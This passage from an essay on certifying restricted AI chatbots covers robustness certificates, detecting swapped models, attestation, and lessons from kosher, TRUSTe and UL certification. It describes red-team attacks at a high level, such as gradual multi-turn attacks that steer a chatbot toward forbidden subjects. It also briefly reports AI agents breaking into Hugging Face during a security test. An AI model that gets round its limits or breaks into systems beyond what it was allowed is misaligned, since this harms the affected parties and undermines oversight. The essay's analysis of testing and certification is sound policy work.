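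The proof also shows only that the classifier's verdict stays the same, not that the verdict was correct. If the classifier misses a harmful request, the proof gives no protection against that request or its variations.

Other mathematical certificates have similar limits. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes a method that erases parts of a prompt and checks what remains. The method is slow, and it wrongly flags more harmless prompts as it covers longer additions. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in a prompt, and its certificate assumed that an attack always fails once a set number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds in practice and replaced it with a probabilistic one.

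Liu and colleagues extended certificates to whole conversations, relying on the fact that a conversation that stays on one kind of subject tends to stay safe. In one worked example, this raised the guaranteed chance of safety over 20 turns from 12% to 24%. Their proof covers changes of up to five characters around a set of reference messages. They acknowledge that it doesn't apply to attacks that work through meaning, such as leading a chatbot gradually towards a forbidden subject. When they tested such attacks, the models stayed safe more often than the guarantee required, but those results are test evidence and not part of the proof.

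A mathematical certificate could still serve a narrow purpose, such as showing that a classifier won't miss a known dangerous request because of a typing error. But a buyer who sees "certified robust" on a chatbot would probably think it means much more.

### Whether people are using the model that passed

Even a perfect test covers only the model that the testers had. The company may later change the model, its standing instructions or a classifier, and a reseller may substitute a cheaper version. In either case, users would see the same name and chat window.

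Gao and colleagues developed a test for such changes that needs only a few answers per prompt. They send the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service they are checking, and collect about ten answers to each prompt from both. Answers vary even when they come from a single model, so the test compares them position by position and checks whether the two sets differ from each other more than answers within each set do. If the difference is too large to be chance, the service is probably running something other than the trusted model.

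In the summer of 2024, researchers used this test on 31 services at nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models. Each check cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that didn't match those of the models Meta had published, and some differed from the original as much as a different model would. Most companies hadn't disclosed any changes, but the cause may have been innocent, such as storing the weights less precisely to save memory.

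A certifier can use the method on a closed model too, by saving a set of answers on the day of the examination and comparing new answers with them every month. In trials, the test usually detected fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples, even when the training material was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It detected most model swaps every time, but was less reliable with closely related models. A new instruction about a single subject might change only the answers on that subject, so the certifier should include prompts close to the limit. The test also can't show whether a change made the limit weaker or stronger, so the certifier needs to examine the model again when the test detects one.

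Later work found worse problems among unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the makers don't sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of 24 models sold by three of these resellers with the typical patterns, or fingerprints, of known models, and 11 of the 24 failed this test. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

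Some resold models gave less harmful answers than the original, and others scored nearly twice as high for harm. Someone who tested a limit through a reseller could therefore approve or reject the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint is evidence, but not proof, of which model is running. Passing once also doesn't show that the reseller will run the same model next week.

Cryptographic attestation can give stronger evidence, if the company cooperates. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip that the machine's other software can't read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the process. When a company loads a program into the protected area, the chip calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program. Someone checking the machine remotely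 sends it a random number. The chip returns a report containing the hash and that number, signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Because the number is new each time, the company can't reuse an old report.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to AI tests. The company loads its model into the protected area and the auditor loads the test. The protected area then runs the test and publishes a signed result containing hashes of the model's weights and code. Users can later receive proof that an answer came from the audited model. The auditor never has to see the weights, and the company never has to see the test questions, so it can't prepare the model for them.

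The proof shows only that the model is the one that was tested, and it can't make up for a bad test. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The hash has to include the standing instructions and classifiers as well as the model, or the company could weaken the instructions or classifiers without anyone noticing. Even a harmless update changes the hash, so a company that updates its chatbot every week would need a quick way to have changes approved. Purely mathematical proofs would not need special chips, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one result from a small image-recognition model.

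An open-weight model is easier to identify. Its developer can publish the hash of the certified file, and anyone who downloads a copy can check that its hash matches. This protects a hospital or school that wants the restricted version, but someone who has removed the restrictions won't check.

### A claim that evidence could support

No test can show that a chatbot never does the forbidden thing, though most people would like a certificate to say so. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a description of a model's abilities that doesn't say how testers drew them out is really a description of a test set-up. A certificate therefore has to describe the set-up. If the model is supposed to lack an ability, that would include the fine-tuning the testers tried and the number of tokens they allowed. If the model has the ability but is blocked from using it, that would include the attackers' skill,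 time and money.

An expiry date for a test result matters even if the product stays the same, because people keep finding new attacks. Nobody has established how long a result stays useful, so the three months in the example below are a guess.

The example uses StudyTalk, an invented chatbot for teenagers. The test covers 3,000 conversations because people could realistically read that many, and finding no failures in them would put an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate.

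> We tested StudyTalk 3.2 between 11 and 29 January 2027, using accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17. This certificate covers only romantic and sexual roleplay in typed English, and applies only to the model, standing instructions and classifiers whose hashes appear below. We ran 3,000 conversations of up to 20 turns, based on a random sample of requests from teenagers in a trial. Our staff read all of them and found no forbidden roleplay. We are 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations of this kind would contain any. Four specialists then spent 200 hours trying to get round the limit, and $15,000 on automated attacks. They found no method that worked on more than three quarters of our test requests. They found two methods that each worked on one request, and we have reported both to the company. A more skilled or persistent attacker may find others. This certificate expires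 on 30 April 2027 or when the company changes the model, instructions or classifiers, whichever comes first.

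## Who could certify restricted AI

The invented StudyTalk certificate doesn't name the body that issued it. That body had to pay its testers and persuade the company to cooperate. It also needed a reason to report bad results, even if the company was paying it. A developer, community body, private certifier, insurer or government could do this work. They differ in who pays them, what they can examine, what they lose if they are wrong and whom they answer to.

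### Developers and community bodies

Developers pay for their own tests and can examine everything, including the weights and the records of how people use a product. That is why so much of the evidence on hacking limits comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer whose limit fails can lose customers, face lawsuits or, like Anthropic in June 2026, have to take a model off sale. But it answers to its owners, who would rather sell a product than publish results that discourage buyers, and outsiders can rarely check its figures. However good its tests are, ISO/IEC would class its statement about its own product as only a declaration.

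A community body answers to the people who want the limit, or at least to their leaders. Israel's carriers pay the Rabbinical Committee, and their contracts give the committee a direct link to their systems. The committee loses little when it makes mistakes, even blocking a crisis hotline, because subscribers can't easily leave.

The committee would struggle to get such terms from an AI company. The carriers gave in because Haredim were a large group of customers in a small country. If every Haredi Israeli boycotted ChatGPT, OpenAI would lose little more than one weekly user in a thousand. A rabbinical committee could still certify a small product built on OpenAI's model, such as Kosher.Chat, but it could examine only as much of the model as OpenAI lets the product's maker see.

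Communal control also weakens when members can leave. The legal scholar Timothy Lytton, in *Jewish Foodways and Religious Self-Governance*, describes a thousand-year-old model in which Jewish communal bodies regulated kosher food with state backing. The model failed in the United States, where people who disliked one congregation's rules could join another and communal leaders had no legal power over butchers.

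### How American kosher labels came to be trusted

In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher in the city wasn't. Industry and consumer groups put the figure at 50 to 65%. Kosher slaughter was slow and expensive, and buyers couldn't see the difference, so butchers had a strong incentive to cheat. By the late 1930s the city and the state together had 16 inspectors for 18,000 kosher food businesses.

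In *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, Lytton (2014) traces the improvement partly to packaged food. Inspecting a factory that makes cake mix adds very little to the cost of each box, so the manufacturer has little to gain by cheating. Certification could also raise sales. Alexander Rosenberg, who took over the Orthodox Union's certification service in 1950, told food executives that kosher buyers lived mostly in big cities, where a small rise in sales could win a product a better place on the shelf. A marketing manager at Duncan Hines said sales of its cake mix to ordinary shoppers rose 40% in two months.

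Until then, companies had usually paid individual rabbis directly for their approval. Rosenberg had the companies pay the Union's central office instead, which gave its rabbis a fixed salary whether or not a product passed. Other agencies did the same, and also trained inspectors in food chemistry, banned gifts from clients, and kept the staff who brought in business out of decisions about standards.

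These rules protect the inspector more than the agency, which still depends on manufacturers for its income. Lytton attributes the agencies' reliability largely to the market they compete in. Enough shoppers look for the label to make manufacturers willing to pay for a trusted one, so agencies compete on reputation. More than 300 agencies operate in the United States, but five control over 80% of the market, which makes it easier to agree on common standards and put pressure on careless rivals.

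The agencies also depend on one another. If one agency certifies a vanilla extract, the agency that certifies an ice cream containing it has to decide whether to accept that judgment. A mistake about the vanilla would make the ice cream non-kosher too, so the ice cream's certifier has a reason to check.

Religious Jews make up only 8% of the Americans who buy food because it is kosher. The others have reasons such as health, taste or a milk intolerance. But the religious buyers read ingredient lists closely, phone the certifying agencies about suspicious labels and tell their friends about mistakes. The agencies respond with frequent public alerts and recalls. Many of their staff also believe that eating non-kosher food harms the soul, even if the person eats it by accident, which gives them a reason beyond their jobs to prevent mistakes.

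The Orthodox Union certifies about half a million products a year, investigates around 500 doubtful uses of its symbol and acts on about 50. These are the agency's own figures, and they leave out mistakes nobody noticed. New York State provides a partial check. Its inspectors visited kosher food factories more than 3,700 times between 2005 and 2010 and found four violations.

In an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Lytton recommends kosher certification as a model for finance and health care but acknowledges that private certifiers can fail badly. One food auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Competing for clients can tempt any certifier to be lenient, but the kosher agencies also had to satisfy customers who would notice lenient certification.

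### Israel's state monopoly

Israel put the state in charge of kosher certification. Under a 1983 law, only local rabbis and the Chief Rabbinate, the state's religious authority, could certify a business as kosher, directly or through rabbis the Rabbinate authorised. Private agencies could only add a further certificate. Israel Democracy Institute's *The Government’s Kashrut Law* (2026) explains that each local rabbi set his own requirements, so a restaurant chain could face different rules in different towns. Most supervisors worked for the businesses they supervised. Auditors found weak oversight and cases of rabbis or council heads using their powers for personal or political ends. Many buyers evidently wanted more than the official certificate, since 88% of the products in food chains carry an additional one.

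In 2021 Matan Kahana, Israel's minister of religious services, passed a reform that let private bodies issue kosher certificates in place of local rabbis. The Rabbinate would license and regulate these bodies. Supporters expected competition to lower costs and make supervision more professional, while the Rabbinate argued that it would confuse consumers. An opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post pointed out that Jewish law doesn't require a central certifier, and that many Israelis already trusted the private agencies more.

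The Rabbinate was supposed to start licensing in January 2023, but the next government planned to reverse the reform, and neither the Rabbinate nor the ministry set up the system. Tzohar, an Orthodox rabbinical organisation, avoided the restriction by labelling food "supervised" instead of "kosher". In June 2026 the High Court ordered the Rabbinate to recognise Tzohar, and the Rabbinate let Tzohar issue certificates in its own name.

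About a week later, the Knesset repealed the reform by 46 votes to 41. *Knesset restores Chief Rabbinate's monopoly over Kashrut certification* (Popivker, 2026) describes the vote as part of an agreement between the coalition and the Haredi parties, much like the deal behind the 2024 law on kosher numbers. The Israeli news site Walla reports that under the new law only the Chief Rabbinate, local rabbis and the military rabbinate can issue certificates.

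Supporters of the repeal emphasise consistency. Kosharot, an organisation that promotes kosher observance, told Israel National News' Hebrew site that the law would bring a uniform standard, better enforcement and proper accreditation for supervisors. Michael Malkieli, a Knesset member from Shas, said it would also lower the cost of living. The Israel Democracy Institute, which is critical of the law, accepts that a uniform standard could help national chains. Under the bill, religious councils would also employ the supervisors, so businesses would no longer pay the people who inspect them. But this depended on new regulations, a wage agreement and a funding arrangement.

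Opponents expect higher costs and less choice. A 2015 Finance Ministry report estimated that kosher certification cost Israel's food market 2.8 billion shekels, and attributed 600 million of that to the monopoly. Businesses may also have to accept supervision that doesn't match their own religious outlook. Tzohar, a would-be competitor with a stake in the outcome, called the law "a step in the wrong direction" in a statement published in Israel National News' *Tzohar slams Kashrut Law* (2026).

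Since Israel barely implemented the reform, we can't tell whether competition would have made its certificates as reliable as American ones or led certifiers to compete by pleasing clients. But the Rabbinate held off its competitors for more than three years just by not licensing them. A government that opens AI certification to competition should not let an existing certifier decide who may compete with it.

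### The seal that attracted worse websites

Private certification went wrong in a different way on the early web. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of privacy seals, charged websites to display its mark. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. SiteAdvisor's software gave a different email address to each web form and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also used isolated virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and check for spyware.

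| Popular websites, 2006 | Passed | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal gives visitors a reason to trust a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In the table, 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites (0.17%) had the seal, compared with 50 of 13,198 untrustworthy ones (0.38%). Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have the seal, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less after seeing the seal.

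Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, where people know something about themselves that the other side can't see, and those with the most to hide are the most eager to take part. A famous shop that customers already trust gains little from a privacy seal, while a company that floods its users with junk mail gains much more. If both can pass the examination, the seal will attract a disproportionate number of bad companies.

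TRUSTe assessed applicants mainly on what they said about themselves. It had revoked two certificates in ten years and had not required any member to change anything after 3,416 complaints. Edelman also judged past members by their later behaviour and found that none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. The reputable early members had made the seal worth having for later ones.

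TRUSTe (2006) rejected these conclusions, replying that about 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. Edelman had also measured junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy rules mostly didn't cover, so a site could follow the rules and still fail his tests. This is a reasonable defence of TRUSTe's examiners, but it doesn't help a visitor who took the seal as a general sign of honesty. The US Federal Trade Commission also alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. The complaint ended in a settlement, which the FTC (2015) approved.

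A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more carefully, and only 3 of its 287 sites failed Edelman's tests. These numbers are too small to show that the seal picked out better sites, but it clearly didn't attract bad ones the way TRUSTe's did. BBBOnLine's approval process was slow, and it issued only 631 certificates before it closed the programme to new applicants.

Kosher agencies also take money from the companies they certify, so payment alone doesn't explain TRUSTe's record. The agencies send inspectors to factories, and religious buyers and rival agencies look for their mistakes. In TRUSTe's case, people who got junk mail usually couldn't tell which website was responsible, and no other certifier relied on TRUSTe being right.

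AI certification could easily repeat TRUSTe's mistakes. A "safe for teenagers" mark would be worth most to a companion app that parents have reason to distrust. If the certifier mainly reads the company's policies, that app can pass as easily as a careful competitor. To prevent this, the certifier has to test the product well enough that bad products fail. That testing costs more and may drive applicants to a cheaper mark.

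### What insurers could add

An insurer has a direct financial reason to find out whether a product is safe. American fire insurers funded the work that became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, which began testing building materials and electrical devices in 1895. Insurers then made coverage conditional on approved materials, and they paid for the resulting fires if UL approved a dangerous one.

UL stopped relying on insurers' money in 1916 and charged manufacturers instead, but it kept safeguards against favoring them. It charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, and outside councils that included insurers and government engineers had to approve its results.

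Insurers could certify restricted AI. An AI company would pay premiums to an insurer that requires access to its models as a condition of the policy. The insurer would answer to its owners and its own regulators, and would lose money if it underestimated a risk. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024) mentions AI insurance as a possible source of certification.

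Insurance would suit some limits much better than others. Insurers could cover lawsuits over harm to children, but they need to know what such claims cost, and Character.AI settled its cases for an undisclosed sum. A filter company might insure itself against customers demanding refunds, but nobody can put a price on a student's religious doubts. An epidemic could cost far more than any insurer could pay, so the policy would cap the payout, and the insurer would have no financial reason to care about losses above the cap. If someone restores dangerous knowledge to an open-weight model and causes harm, that person probably has no insurance.

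### AI schemes in late 2026

Most of the new schemes aim to create private AI certifiers under some public supervision. California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", which will be auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks. No company has to hire one. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets the audited company pay its auditor at market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. Each organisation must send the state a yearly report on its methods and funding, and the state can suspend or drop any that break the rules.

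The law became weaker as it moved through the legislature. An earlier draft, quoted by the California State Assembly, defined an audit as an examination of the AI system or model itself against state law or an advanced safety standard. The final law defines it as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs for compliance. As with the child safety audits, a company with sound procedures could pass even if its chatbot's limits are poor.

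The lawmakers also removed the main reason to want a certificate. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves an early version under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That presumption would have created a lot of demand for certificates, but also a strong incentive to find the most lenient certifier. According to the California Legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California both opposed an earlier draft, perhaps for opposite reasons. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case.

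Certifiers have to invest before they earn anything. The Schwartz Reisman Institute found that they won't invest without a clear sign that companies will want certificates, and suggested that governments with large budgets could give that sign by favouring certified products.

Fathom, a group that campaigns for this kind of verification and sponsored the California bill, has had some success in other states. Fathom (2026) reported that Virginia's governor signed a law in April, though it only orders a study of the idea. It also reported that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot in which expert organisations would assess whether AI products meet safety standards set by the state. As described, the Connecticut pilot comes closer to certifying a product than California's law does.

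AVERI, a non-profit institute launched in January 2026 by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, works on standards for auditing the most advanced AI companies. It has proposed several levels of assurance, ranging from one that resembles the limited outside testing companies already arrange to one reliable enough for a treaty between states. The audits would cover a company's safety and security practices as a whole, so testing a particular limit would be only one part of an audit.

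The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a formal check against the law, for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers usually do this check themselves. Outside assessors mainly check some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. A filtered chatbot usually would not need a conformity assessment. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to test them for serious risks, and the EU's AI Office can also evaluate these models itself.

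| Scheme | What an outsider examines | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Internal controls and procedures | No |
| California's child safety audits | Policies, and records of the company's tests | Yes, from 2029 for large companies |
| Connecticut's pilot | Whether a product meets state standards | No |
| AVERI's proposed audits | A company's safety and security practices | No |
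| EU conformity assessment | Procedures and technical documents, in a minority of cases | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| UK and US government testing | Particular abilities and safeguards | Mostly no |

Governments do the most specific testing. The UK's AI Security Institute attacks models' safeguards and measures what the models can do without them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements with their developers. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs clients. Both can also use secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that no private certifier could get.

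Both government testers still depend heavily on companies for access, and neither issues a mark buyers could look for. They answer to ministers, who may have other aims, such as attracting AI companies or controlling who gets a new model. If a tester misses something, voters may never find out, and an injured person would probably have trouble suing.

Private testers also depend on the companies they examine. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article from the California State Senate, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR evidently criticised the agents' conduct anyway, but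 few testers could afford such an investigation if the company refused to help.

### Could kosher certification work for AI?

Some religious writers want AI to be certified the way kosher food is. Jewish Vues' *Judaism and AI Design Ethics Part 2* argues that observant Jews should demand "kosher-certified" AI, including a kosher version of ChatGPT. The essay's main precedent is the rabbinical endorsement printed in a book. Rabbis couldn't control Christian printers, so they told Jewish readers which books to buy. When two editions of the same law code appeared in sixteenth-century Venice, Rabbi Moses Isserles ruled that Jews in Poland could buy only the legitimate one. The essay expresses hope that other traditionalist communities will put similar pressure on AI companies.

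People who work on AI policy have also heard the idea. David Zvi Kalman (2026), a research fellow at the Shalom Hartman Institute, a Jewish research centre, discussed kosher supervision as a model for AI certification on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare.

The analogy between restricted AI and kosher food holds at first, because buyers can't check either product for themselves. Lytton (2023), in *Private Third-Party Verification of Product Claims*, uses kosher food to build a general model for certifying qualities that a product's appearance doesn't reveal. A chatbot's limits are one such quality. A parent can try a few questions, but this reveals little more about the limits than looking at a sausage reveals about whether it is kosher.

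Inspecting AI is much harder than inspecting food, though. A food inspector can list the ingredients and look at the equipment, and the recipe usually stays the same until the next visit. Certifiers can't examine a chatbot's components this way or count on it staying the same between inspections.

Makers of restricted chatbots also have little control over the AI models they build on. A biscuit company whose vanilla loses its certificate can buy vanilla elsewhere, but few companies make leading AI models, and OpenAI has no commercial reason to ask a rabbi to inspect one. An open-weight model would be a better choice because the certifier could examine it closely, and the chatbot's maker could keep running the same copy on its own computers, where users can't alter it. But it would probably be less capable than the newest closed models, which gives some users a reason to go elsewhere.

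Demand is a more serious difference between certifying food and certifying restricted AI. A kosher cake mix tastes the same to everybody, so Duncan Hines could certify its ordinary product and gain customers without losing any. A restricted chatbot does less than the ordinary one, so its maker has to build a separate version and recover the cost of certification from the people who want the limit. There might be enough parents to cover that cost, but a single Hasidic community is probably too small. An alliance of traditionalist communities could share the cost if its members could agree on what to forbid.

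Kosher agencies also get free help from their strictest customers. Someone who keeps kosher and finds milk in a product labelled dairy-free will want the agency to know. When a limit is imposed on users, the people most likely to discover a failure are often the ones who benefit from it. A teenager who discovers that a chatbot will play a forbidden role has a reason to keep quiet, like the yeshiva students who protected a loophole in their phones. The certifier would therefore have to pay testers to pose as users, as Common Sense does. Adults who chose their own limit could report failures as kosher shoppers do, so the kosher model would suit them best.

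### Who sets the standard

Someone also has to decide whether StudyTalk's limit of one failure in 1,000 conversations is good enough, and whether romantic roleplay is the right thing to forbid. Testers can measure the failure rate, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to make these decisions. The Schwartz Reisman Institute found that draft standards for AI management either left "responsible" undefined or defined it in ways that society might not agree with. It wants governments to set the objectives and certifiers to check whether products meet them.

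Religious communities are better placed than governments to decide what religious filters should block. A government should not rule on whether a chatbot may discuss doubts about God with an adult who doesn't want it to. Kosher agencies mostly follow a common standard that matches the views of strict consumers, though some offer more lenient or more demanding ones. Filters could work the same way. Satmar and Chabad could publish different rules about Zionism and pay the same technical firm to test products against both.

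Keeping the two jobs separate also makes mistakes easier to identify. The Rabbinical Committee does both, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it blocked a clinic as a matter of policy or by mistake. If a published standard protected calls to medical services, the clinic could show that the committee had broken its own rules.

Products for children need minimum limits set by law, because the child doesn't choose the product and the parent may not understand it. Communities and companies could add stricter limits for families who want them. California has started to write minimum limits into law. The law would serve its purpose much better if it required auditors to test the chatbot itself, using randomly chosen accounts and questions the company hasn't seen, instead of checking the company's procedures.

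The case for a government role in certification is strongest for hacking and dangerous biology, because the victims are usually people who never bought the product. When an attacker uses AI-written code to encrypt a hospital's records for ransom, the hospital has no say in which AI the attacker uses, and the attacker wouldn't choose a better certified one. Private firms can do much of the testing, as they already do for Anthropic, but a government should decide how much effort a safeguard has to withstand and publish that standard before a model goes on sale.
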